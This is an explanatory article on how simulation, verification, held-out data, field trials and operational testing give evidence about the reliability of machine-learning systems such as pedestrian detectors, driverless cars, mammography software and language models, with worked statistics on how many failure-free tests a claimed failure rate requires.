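# Simulation and operational testing as evidence that machine-learning systems are reliable, and the limits of that evidence

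## Why learned systems are judged by testing

A machine-learning system is a computer program whose behaviour comes mainly from examples. Its developers choose a mathematical form, usually a neural network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and a training procedure adjusts those numbers until the outputs fit the examples well. Driverless cars, programs that look for tumours in scans, and chatbots all work this way. Whoever decides to put such a system into service needs some idea of how often it will fail. Engineers mostly estimate this by running the system on stored data, in simulation, on test tracks and in real use, and counting the failures.

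A car's pedestrian detector uses a neural network to mark the people in camera images, and other software brakes if someone is in the way. Suppose the maker requires the detector to report every person in the car's path while there is still room to stop. A *failure* is an outcome that breaks a stated requirement, so late and missing reports are both failures. A *demand* is one occasion on which the system must act correctly, here one encounter with a person in the car's path. The *failure rate* is the probability of failure per demand, or the expected number of failures per hour or mile, under stated conditions of use. *Reliability* is the probability of working without failure over a stated amount of use under those conditions. If each encounter ends in failure independently with probability *p*, the reliability over *n* encounters is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A detector that fails once in 10,000 encounters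 on average would have about a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 of them without a failure.

The *operational design domain* is the set of places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the maker intends the system to work. For a car, this might be city streets below 50 km/h, by day or under street lighting, without snow. The *operational profile* is the probability distribution of the situations that arise in actual use. Two cars may both stay inside the same design domain, but one driven in a university town encounters far more cyclists and groups of people stepping off the kerb at night than one driven in a suburb of wide roads. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, adopts the conclusion from older software engineering that reliability depends on the user as well as the program, since two people can run identical software and encounter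 its faults at quite different rates.

What counts as one demand is partly a matter of choice, and the same detector would have a different failure rate if one counted single camera images instead of encounters. For a language model, Zhao notes that one prompt and its response may count as a demand in a narrow service, whereas resolving a billing dispute can take several turns and succeeds or fails as a whole.

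### Specification and inspection

Engineers who build conventional safety software, such as the code that shuts down a chemical plant, write a specification of what the program must do, compare the code with it, and sometimes prove mathematically that the two agree, in addition to running the program. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, attribute the very high reliability of some conventional systems to such specifications, and think learned systems are unlikely to reach it the same way.

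It is hard to define "pedestrian" precisely enough for a machine to recognize one. Merriam-Webster's definition is "a person going on foot", which read literally excludes someone in a wheelchair. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) discusses this example and concludes that "person" is closer to what the designers meant. But a camera produces a grid of pixel values, and someone still has to specify which grids contain a person. A rule might require legs, a torso, arms and a head, but *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) points out that nobody can specify those either. In practice, according to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), developers specify the concept by including examples of pedestrians in the training set. These examples define the right answer only for the images in that set.

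Partial specifications are possible and useful. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) includes the rule that a newly detected object must receive a class within one second and keep it until the object disappears. The motivating case is the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, in which the sensors of an Uber test vehicle detected a pedestrian but its software did not settle on one consistent class for her. A computer can check this rule, but the rule does not require the class to be correct, so a detector that promptly and consistently labelled every pedestrian a traffic cone would comply. Engineers want something closer to "detect everything that should affect the driving, and nothing else", and *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) treats the formal statement of that requirement as an open problem.

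Inspection is difficult for a different reason, which is that a single weight in a network has no readable role. In ordinary code, a reviewer can see that a comparison points the wrong way or that a variable called "distance" never gets a value. Bensalem and colleagues observe that neurons lack the clear meaning of program variables, so measures of test thoroughness borrowed from software, such as the share of statements that the tests have run, may be unrelated to the properties that matter.

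Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a network's internal activity means. A common method is to train a second network to imitate part of the first while using only a few active units at a time, and to give each unit a human-readable label. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested how stable these readings are when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning. They compared the 20 most active units before and after, scoring 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. For one such imitation of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the score averaged 0.37 across the layers when a single word was replaced with a synonym and 0.13 when the sentence was rephrased. An imitation of the newer Gemma 2 2B scored higher, at 0.78 and 0.54. Some of the instability comes from the models themselves, as GPT-2 changed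 its prediction of the next word fragment for 21% of the one-word replacements. Such readings can suggest what an engineer should investigate, but they fall far short of a code review that could clear a system for use.

### What proofs about networks cover

Proof would be better than simulation or operational testing, because it covers cases that nobody has run. Verifying a network *f* means proving that a given property holds for *f*(*x*) for every input *x* in a set *X* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*). The property that researchers study most is *local robustness*, which holds for an image *x*₀ with correct class *c* if the network answers *c* for every image *x* with ‖*x* − *x*₀‖ ≤ ε. Usually, these are all the images in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε.

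A verification tool cannot try all those images, so it pushes ranges of values through the network layer by layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a small example of how these ranges can become too wide. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and let one layer compute *y*₁ = *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *y*₂ = *x*₁ − *x*₂. Each result lies between −2 and 2. If the next layer adds them, the sum is 2*x*₁, which also lies between −2 and 2, but a tool that tracks only the ranges of *y*₁ and *y*₂, and not how they are related, can only conclude that the sum lies between −4 and 4. It therefore cannot prove that the sum never exceeds 3, although that is true. Better tools keep track of how each value depends on the original input, and when the bounds are still too loose they split the problem into cases. For common networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values on and turn negative ones into zero,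 verification is NP-complete, and the number of cases can grow exponentially in the worst case.

Even so, verification tools have become strong. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) covers 8 teams and 25 sets of problems in the field's annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 tools and 30 sets. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by finding a counterexample. It proved all 18 properties set for VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Size alone largely ruled out verifying a network when Bensalem and colleagues surveyed the field in 2023, but it no longer does. The runner-up's makers built their tool in two months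 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

The scope of the proofs has grown more slowly. The competition's closest match to the pedestrian detector is an object detector, a version of the YOLO network with a much smaller core and images of 52 by 52 pixels. The winner solved 66 of the 72 problems for this detector. Each problem is to determine whether at least one box still marks the same object with enough confidence under small changes to one given image. According to *LipSSD* (2026), formal verification is not yet applicable to large detection models and datasets, and Ladner and Althoff say the same of complete language models. The share of images with a guarantee also falls quickly as ε grows. Ladner and colleagues describe classifiers trained specifically to make proofs easier. One classified 83.5% of small test photographs correctly and had a proof of robustness for 66.0% of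 them at a change of 2/255 of the pixel range. For a classifier of the same design trained for changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

Proofs reach much further where the inputs are a handful of physical quantities. The competition includes ACAS Xu, a family of networks that advise aircraft on turns to avoid a collision. They take five numbers describing the aircraft's situation, engineers can state in those numbers what a sensible turn is, and three tools settled all 186 problems. For camera images, nobody can write down the set *X*, because no formula yet describes all the ways glare, drizzle and a tilted umbrella change a picture of a person. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) argues that the limit in automated driving is likewise the model of the disturbances a vehicle meets, rather than the solver. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) gives this difficulty as the reason research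 has concentrated on local robustness, which stays well defined when a full functional specification is impractical or impossible.

A robustness proof therefore applies only to inputs close to one image whose correct label was already known. Robustness alone does not make a classifier reliable. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that answers "dog" to everything, which is perfectly robust but wrong whenever the image is not of a dog.

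### Why accuracy on held-out data is a different quantity

Developers routinely keep some labelled examples out of training and measure how often the finished system gets them right. This held-out accuracy is the figure that most published comparisons report, and it is easy to mistake for reliability. The difference shows in the definition. With one input *x* as the demand, both Zhao and Dong and colleagues write the probability of failure as

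P(failure) = Σ I(*x*) · Op(*x*),

where I(*x*) is 1 if the system fails on *x* and 0 if it does not, and Op(*x*) is the probability that *x* comes up next in use. Held-out error estimates the same sum with the dataset's frequencies in place of Op.

Suppose 90% of the held-out images show daylight and 10% show night, and the detector misses people in 1% of the day images and 10% of the night images. Its held-out error is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%. The same detector's error rate would be 5.5%, nearly three times as high, in a taxi fleet that does half its driving after dark. The average also gives every mistake the same weight. Dong and colleagues distinguish misclassifying a red traffic light as green, which is dangerous, from misclassifying green as red, which mostly causes delay.

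Held-out tests usually score each image separately, so the overall accuracy doesn't show whether errors are isolated or come in long runs. A detector that misses every hundredth image and one that misses 100 images in a row once in every 10,000 are both 99% accurate. At 20 images per second, the first fails for a twentieth of a second at a time and recovers on the next image. The second fails for five seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 70 metres.

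Stored images also come from a past drive, usually with somebody else in control, whereas in service the detector's output affects what the camera records next. If the detector reports a person late, the car brakes hard, which dips the nose and shifts the view when a steady image matters most. An earlier report would have let the car slow gently and given the camera a longer view of the person. A chatbot's misleading first answer likewise shapes the user's second question, an effect that a file of separate questions with reference answers does not capture.

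### From stored data to the open road

Engineers respond to these gaps with a sequence of tests, each closer to real use than the one before. The first uses held-out data. It is more convenient than any later stage because it is inexpensive, repeats exactly, injures nobody, and lets a computer score millions of images without supervision.

In a *closed-loop simulation*, the system's actions change what it encounters next, so a late detection leads to late braking and perhaps to a simulated collision. Engineers can vary one thing at a time, for example by having a child step out from behind a parked van at a thousand different moments. But simulation takes computing power, and its images and simulated people may differ from real ones in ways that affect the network's behavior (the *reality gap*).

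On a closed track, the brakes, wet asphalt and camera lens are real, but the pedestrians are dummies and staff can stage only a limited number of runs a day. The engineers also choose what happens, so the frequency of events on the track doesn't show how often they happen in traffic. A supervised trial on public roads, one form of *field trial*, replaces the staged events with real ones. A safety driver reduces the risk but also interferes with part of the measurement, because when the driver takes over, somebody has to work out afterwards whether the car would have stopped by itself. For a customer-service chatbot, the corresponding stage is a period in which staff read each draft before it goes out.

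Only unsupervised service samples the operational profile itself with nobody standing by to correct the system. A large fleet can also collect more driving data than any trial. But the public bears the risk before the evidence arrives, engineers cannot control the conditions, and some failures go unrecorded because no one was watching for them. According to *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Koopman and Wagner argued in 2018 that whole-vehicle testing alone cannot give the confidence that deployment requires, chiefly because demonstrating a very low failure rate takes an enormous number of demands.

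### Looking for faults and estimating a rate

Engineers can use the same test track and simulator either to find failures and repair their causes or to estimate how often the system will fail in use. According to *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019), Frankl and colleagues named the first *debug testing* and the second *operational testing*. To find failures, engineers choose difficult cases, such as darkness, unusual postures and partly hidden people. They can't estimate a failure rate that way, because the estimate requires cases sampled as they would occur in use. Most of those cases are ordinary, so *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (2021) describes operational testing as an inefficient way to find bugs.

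Confusing the failure rate on hard test scenes with the failure rate in use can mislead in either direction. Suppose engineers stage 1,000 hard scenes and the pedestrian detector fails in 200. That 20% does not estimate how often the detector will fail in use. If scenes that hard make up one encounter in 10,000, and the detector fails in one ordinary encounter in 100,000, the rate in use is about 0.0001 × 0.2 + 0.00001 = 0.00003, or three failures per 100,000 encounters. If the engineers then retrain the network and failures in the hard scenes fall from 200 to 100, the failure rate on the test falls by half, but the rate in use falls by only a third, to two per 100,000. If the retraining also doubled the failure rate in ordinary encounters, the rate in use would return to three per 100,000, and the test on hard scenes would not show the increase.

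The classic evidence that faults differ this much comes from conventional software. Zhao cites Adams's study of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. Removing 100 such faults lowers the failure rate by 100/5,000 = 0.02 failures per year. Removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2, ten times as much. Fixing many bugs can therefore improve reliability very little, and a program with many known faults can be more reliable than one with few.

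One test campaign can serve both purposes if the engineers plan for it. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021) presents DeepEST, a method that picks test cases from operational data to find many failures while still estimating accuracy in use. The estimate is possible because the testers record how much more often they tested each kind of case than it would occur in use, and can scale its failures back down accordingly. In the example above, the correction depends entirely on the figure of one hard encounter in 10,000, which staging more hard scenes would not help establish.

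## How many tests a failure rate requires

Suppose engineers test a pedestrian detector on 1,000 encounters sampled exactly as they occur in use, and it never fails. The observed failure rate is zero, but a detector that fails once in 10,000 encounters would usually have no failures in this test either. The engineers can still calculate how high the failure rate could be before such a result became implausible.

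For a failure rate *p*, the probability of a clean record over *n* independent encounters is the reliability, (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, engineers often rule out any value of *p* that would make this probability 5% or less. To rule out a given *p*, they need

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln 0.05 is −2.996, so *n* is about 3/*p*. If *n* tests produce no failures, the *upper confidence bound* on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that the detector fails in fewer than one encounter in 1,000 takes 2,995 encounters without a failure by the exact formula and 3,000 by the approximation. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits the classic discussion to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed in 1983 that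 seeing no events does not show that the risk is zero.

The 95% describes the procedure. If many teams tested many systems and calculated their bounds this way, at least 95% of the bounds would lie above the true rates. The chance that this particular detector's true rate is below its bound may not be 95%, because that also depends on what one had reason to believe before the test. A stricter standard requires more tests, with 99% confidence taking about 4.6/*p* clean tests. Making several claims at once also requires more. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) suggests dividing the permitted 5% among the claims. For ten claims, this raises the requirement for each to about 5.3/*p*.

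*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to safety tests of language models. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful answer to any of them, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or one in 174. A model with a true failure rate of one in 1,000 would have a 59% chance of the same perfect score. The largest of the eight test sets in the paper has 2,100 prompts, which is still too few to rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000.

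When testing is measured in miles or hours, the same reasoning applies to either unit. Let λ be the expected number of failures per mile. If failures occur independently at a constant rate, the number in *t* miles follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ*t*, and the probability of no failures is e^(−λ*t*). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives λ = 3.00/*t*, the same rule with miles in place of tests.

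### What observed failures cost

When a test produces *k* failures, the bound is the rate at which *k* or fewer would have had only a 5% chance. Writing μ for the expected number of failures in the whole test, one solves

e^(−μ) (1 + μ + μ²/2! + … + μᵏ/*k*!) = 0.05

and divides μ by *n*. Physicists who count rare particle events use the same calculation, and the Particle Data Group's *Statistics* (2026) lists the solutions in its reference tables.

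| Failures observed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Tests needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/*n* | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.74/*n* | 4,740 |
| 2 | 6.30/*n* | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.75/*n* | 7,750 |
| 10 | 16.96/*n* | 16,960 |

The engineers have to choose the row before testing begins. Suppose they plan 3,000 encounters, see one failure, and extend the test to 4,740, passing the detector if it doesn't fail again. A detector with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 can then pass with no failures in the first 3,000 encounters, or with one failure there and none in the next 1,740. This raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%, and further extensions would raise it more.

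A test that permits no failures is short, but it rejects many good systems. A detector that fails on average once in 3,000 encounters has a third of the allowed failure rate, yet it has only a 37% chance of completing 3,000 encounters without a failure. It would pass the test of 16,960 encounters, which allows up to ten failures, about 97% of the time.

### Life-critical software

Civil aviation commonly requires systems whose failure could bring down an aircraft to have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

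Butler and Finelli (1991) calculated in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* how long it would take to test software with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a 10-hour mission. The software's mean time to failure is 10 / −ln(1 − 10⁻⁹), or about 10¹⁰ hours. If engineers run several copies at once and replace any that fail, the expected wait for the first failure is 10¹⁰ hours divided by the number of copies.

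| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A failure-free demonstration at 95% confidence would take three times as long. A test that stops at the first failure is also a poor one. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a longer version of the paper, Butler and Finelli set the pass mark so that adequate software would be wrongly rejected 5% of the time. Software that fails ten times as often as allowed would then pass more than half the time. Waiting for the third failure cuts that chance to about 1%, but with 10,000 copies under test the expected wait is 342 years.

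Testing time depends on the number of inputs, so software that receives inputs less often is easier to test. If a computer can run one test in a tenth of a second, the expected testing time before the first failure is 1.14 million years for a program that receives ten inputs a second in service, but 32 years for one that receives an input every hour. Butler and Finelli doubted that this would help much in practice, because flight-control software receives inputs at the faster rate, slower systems usually take longer to process each input, and someone has to check each answer.

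Extrapolating from the progress of debugging does not remove the need for very long tests. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, and each later repair takes longer to reach and improves the program less. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, removing bugs reduced a program's failure probability from 0.98 to 0.00077 per input over six measurements. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target once engineers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the last one would take an expected 340,000 years. Progress also slows at modest reliability. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini report for a command and control system, the accumulated test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure at the 40th failure and 70 times at the 130th.

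Another proposal is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails on one input in a million and the versions fail independently, two or more fail together on about three inputs in 10¹². Engineers could then test each version to a feasible level and calculate the combined failure rate from the individual rates. That calculation is valid only if the failures are independent, and Knight and Leveson, who tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, found far more coincident failures than independent failures would produce. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Butler and Finelli note that if the versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it.

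One response is to require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear industry guidelines that did not allow claims of a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software. Separate safety mechanisms had to supply the rest of the required reliability. About 30,000 representative demands without a failure would support a claim of 10⁻⁴.

### An even chance of as long again

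A confidence bound does not directly give the probability that a system will work tomorrow. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that probability with Bayes' theorem, which combines a prior belief about the failure rate λ with the evidence of the test. To represent an observer who knows almost nothing, they treated every value of λ as equally plausible beforehand. After *t* hours without a failure, the observer's belief about λ has the density *t*e^(−λ*t*), and the probability of surviving a further *s* hours is

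∫ e^(−λ*s*) *t*e^(−λ*t*) dλ = *t*/(*t* + *s*), integrating over λ from 0 to ∞.

When *s* equals *t*, this probability is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing thus has an even chance of running for another 1,000 hours without failing, a 9% chance of another 10,000, and a 0.1% chance of another million. The same flat prior and data also give a 95% upper limit on λ of 3.00/*t*, as before.

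Littlewood and Strigini concede that the flat prior is unrealistic, since anyone who has watched competent engineers build a system knows something about it. They asked what an observer would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that the system had an even chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, the observer had to start with a 45.8% probability that it would last that long, so the test added only about four percentage points. Almost all the confidence has to come from other evidence, which needs its own justification.

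### How far a driverless car would have to drive

The best-known calculation for a machine-learning system is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Their benchmark is the 2013 rate for human drivers in the United States, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To convert miles into years, they assumed 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

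They first asked how far the cars would have to drive without a death to show that they were no worse than human drivers. The rule of three gives 3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million miles, which would take the fleet 12.5 years. This is a minimum, because cars exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of covering that distance without a death.

Estimating the death rate to within 20% is a different task because it requires observing deaths. The relative precision of a count of *x* events is about 1.96/√*x* at 95% confidence, so a precision of 20% requires (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human death rate, observing that many would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years.

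The last question was how far the cars would have to drive to show that they were better than human drivers, if they in fact caused 20% fewer deaths. For a human rate λ₀ and a car rate λ₁, the distance is

*n* = λ₁ ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))².

Using 1.645 limits to 5% the chance of declaring the cars safer when they are not, and including 0.842 gives cars that really are 20% safer an 80% chance of passing the test. The test then requires 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years. Over that distance, it has to distinguish the roughly 99 deaths the cars would cause from the roughly 124 that human drivers would cause. Without the 0.842, the requirement falls to 5 billion miles, but cars that are 20% safer would fail half the time.

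| Question | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers, with 80% power | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

The distance needed to prove a driverless car safe depends heavily on the size of the improvement, though people often quote the 11 billion miles as if it applied to any driverless car. For a 5% improvement, Kalra and Paddock give 215 billion miles. If the cars caused 80% fewer deaths, the Poisson limits above imply that about 580 million miles would be enough. The cars would pass if they caused at most two deaths over that distance, and they would have about an 87% chance of doing so.

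The assumption of 100 cars is also out of date. Waymo's driverless taxis alone had passed 200 million miles by February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). In a 2025 discussion on a system-safety mailing list, Derek Jones called the 400-year figure silly, since 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that the calculation concerns whether to allow mass operation at all. That decision has to be made before a fleet of 100,000 cars can collect the evidence.

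The human benchmark is also uncertain. The human death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car that matched the drivers of one decade might not match those of the next. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, writes that human rates also vary greatly with conditions, which lets companies choose a flattering comparison.

### What the calculations assume

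The formulas assume that each test is an independent draw. Suppose testers build a set of 10,000 encounters by making 100 versions of each of 100 real ones, varying details such as coats and shadows. If the detector passes all 10,000, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03% on its failure rate. But if the detector handles every version of an encounter alike, the tests provide only as much evidence as 100 independent encounters, and the correct bound is 3%.

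The versions are usually similar but not interchangeable. Statisticians describe this with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if the versions are as informative as new encounters and 1 if they add no information. For groups of size *m*, the standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With *m* = 100 and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 10.9, so the 10,000 tests count as about 917 and the bound is 0.33%. Kaur warns that this correction is a rough guide when failures are rare, and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which the failure rate varies from group to group. In this example, that model gives a bound of about 0.13%, still four times the naive figure.

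Correlations in real test sets can be much stronger. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), which tests language models on advice about industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and results on questions that share a rule have a correlation near 0.9. Its questions therefore provide only as much information as about 130 independent ones, a fortieth of their number. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that allowing for groups of related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test but raised it by only 10% on another. Prompts are also related when an expert sends a model a hundred of them and adapts each to the last reply, so Kaur counts them all as one trial. On the road, one crash can kill several people, so fatal crashes are closer to independent events than deaths are.

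The system must also stay the same throughout the test. Koopman notes that any software update or change in the surroundings could invalidate earlier experience. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it makes the program, and that the direct way to gain confidence in the repaired program is another long run without failure.

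The tests must also come from the operational profile. Suppose all 3,000 failure-free encounters took place in daylight, but a tenth of the encounters in service happen at night. The record bounds the daytime failure rate at 0.1%, but the night-time rate could be anything up to 100%. The bound on the overall rate is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 100%, or about 10%, and more daylight driving would barely lower it.

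Finally, the bound depends on how many failures the testers notice. If they catch only a fraction *d* of them, *n* tests with no recorded failures give a bound of 3/(*dn*), so missing half the failures doubles the bound. Collisions are hard to miss, but a missed tumour may be discovered only years later, and a plausible wrong answer from a chatbot may never be noticed. Undercounting human failures can also distort comparisons. Kalra and Paddock give a rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles for human drivers, and estimate 382 when unreported crashes are included. A company that counted every crash its cars had and compared that rate with the reported figure would make its cars look about twice as bad, relative to human drivers, as they were.

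Strigini accepts that assumptions like these normally fail, but still defends the calculation as a best case. If supporting a claim would take more miles than anyone has driven, even with an unchanged car on unchanged roads, then mileage alone cannot support it when the car and the roads change.

### Counting milder failures instead

Measuring something more frequent than deaths reduces the number of miles required. Human drivers have about 174 reported crashes for every death, and as the table above shows, demonstrating a 20% improvement takes 65 million miles for crashes, compared with 11 billion for deaths. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), Kusano and colleagues compared Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles with human benchmarks and found 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury. Human drivers would cause about 0.08 deaths over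 that distance, so a record of no deaths would have been almost no evidence of a lower death rate. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) also notes that the driving behind Waymo's published comparisons was not enough to claim an improvement in fatal accidents.

To get from crashes to deaths, one needs the share of crashes that kill:

deaths per mile = crashes per mile × deaths per crash.

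A driverless car that halves the crash rate will halve deaths only if the average number of deaths per crash stays the same. If that number doubles, total deaths will not fall. There is good reason to expect it to change, because driverless cars and people crash in different ways. A car that brakes for shadows may be hit from behind at low speed fairly often, but the rate of those collisions is little guide to how often the car will fail to see someone crossing a fast road at night. Waymo's reductions differ by type of crash, and were largest for collisions between vehicles at intersections. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* explains that a type of crash that falls by more than the total becomes a smaller share of the crashes that remain. This change in the mix may make the average crash milder or more severe.

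Checking the second factor, deaths per crash, takes as many miles as testing the death rate directly. Suppose the car has half as many crashes as human drivers, or 95 per 100 million miles, and its maker wants to show that its crashes are no deadlier than theirs. By the rule of three, this takes about 3 × 174 = 522 crashes without a death, or about 550 million miles of driving. Showing directly that the car causes at most half as many deaths per mile would take the same distance. Counting crashes therefore saves miles only to the extent that one already has grounds for assuming how often crashes are fatal.

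Medicine has long made this kind of substitution, for instance when a trial measures blood pressure because strokes are too rare. Kaur draws on that experience to set a condition: a substitute measure supports claims about the serious outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the population concerned. For driverless cars, that would mean showing that mild and fatal crashes have common causes, or estimating the risk of death separately for each type of crash and speed of impact. Statistical methods for extrapolating from mild events to severe ones are meant to do this with less data, but they require further assumptions.

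## Field trials and operating records

A developer can test a system on real demands before anyone relies on its answers. In *shadow operation*, the system receives the same inputs as the people doing the job and records what it would do, but its output has no effect, so its mistakes harm nobody. A driverless car's software can run this way while a person drives, and a program that looks for tumours can score scans while radiologists read them without seeing the scores. The demands come from the operational profile, and the developer can compare the system's decisions with the human ones on the same cases.

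For a car, shadow operation has the same weakness as stored images, because somebody else is still driving. If the software would have braked for a cyclist one second later than the driver did, the log shows the disagreement but not whether braking later would have led to a collision. Shadow operation is better suited to medical images because a scan does not change in response to its reader. But if the program marks a scan as suspicious and the radiologists consider it normal, the patient goes home without a biopsy, and nobody learns which reading was correct.

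In ScreenTrustCAD, a breast-screening trial, the researchers departed from pure shadow operation to deal with this. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how two radiologists read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) without seeing the program's result. If the program gave a scan a high enough risk score, the scan then went to the radiologists' consensus meeting even if neither of them had flagged it. Since every scan had all three readings, the researchers could compare combinations of readers on the same women. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus the program found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, with a 95% interval of 1.00 to 1.09. The program alone found 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04). Neither figure counts cancers that all three readers missed.

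### What a supervisor's intervention hides

Suppose the cars in a supervised trial drive a million miles without a crash and their safety drivers take over 40 times. Without those takeovers, the cars would have had between zero and 40 crashes, depending on how many of the takeovers were necessary. Human drivers on city streets have roughly four police-reported crashes per million miles, so the cars are safer than human drivers only if fewer than about four of the takeovers prevented a crash, and the trial does not show how many did. The upper bound of three crashes per million miles calculated from the crash-free record applies only to the car and the safety driver together.

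The number of times drivers take over from a self-driving car is weak evidence of its reliability, because a nervous driver will take over more often than a relaxed one in the same car. Telling drivers to wait until a crash is nearly certain would make each takeover more informative, but it would also make the trial more dangerous. Engineers can rerun the seconds before a takeover in a simulator, without the driver's action, to see whether the car would have crashed, but the result depends on how the simulated road users behave.

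US crash reports show signs of the safety drivers' effect. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes in which the automation was on at some point in the preceding 30 seconds. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, examined the reports filed up to December 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. Among crashes that seemed serious enough for a police report, the automated car was the striking vehicle in 11 of 64 cases with nobody at the wheel, but in only 1 of 41 with a driver in the car. One would expect this if safety drivers prevent many of the car's own errors but can do little about being hit from behind. The two groups also differed in company, route and software, so the comparison cannot isolate the drivers'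 effect, and the reports leave out crashes that drivers prevented by taking over.

### A randomised trial and the wait for missed cancers

A randomised trial assigns cases at random to the new system or to existing practice. Apart from chance differences, the two groups differ only in how they were treated, so the group under existing practice shows what would have happened without the system.

In the MASAI trial, researchers led by Lund University randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's public breast-screening programme to standard reading by two radiologists or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the scans with low and intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The trial therefore measured how well the software and radiologists performed together, leaving the software's own failure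 rate unknown.

The first results looked good. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that 6.4 cancers were found per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without, and that radiologists had 44% less reading to do with AI support. These figures do not show how many cancers each group missed. On the day of screening, a missed cancer looks like a correct negative result, because a woman with a clear result has no further tests. The researchers had to wait until symptoms or another examination led to a diagnosis.

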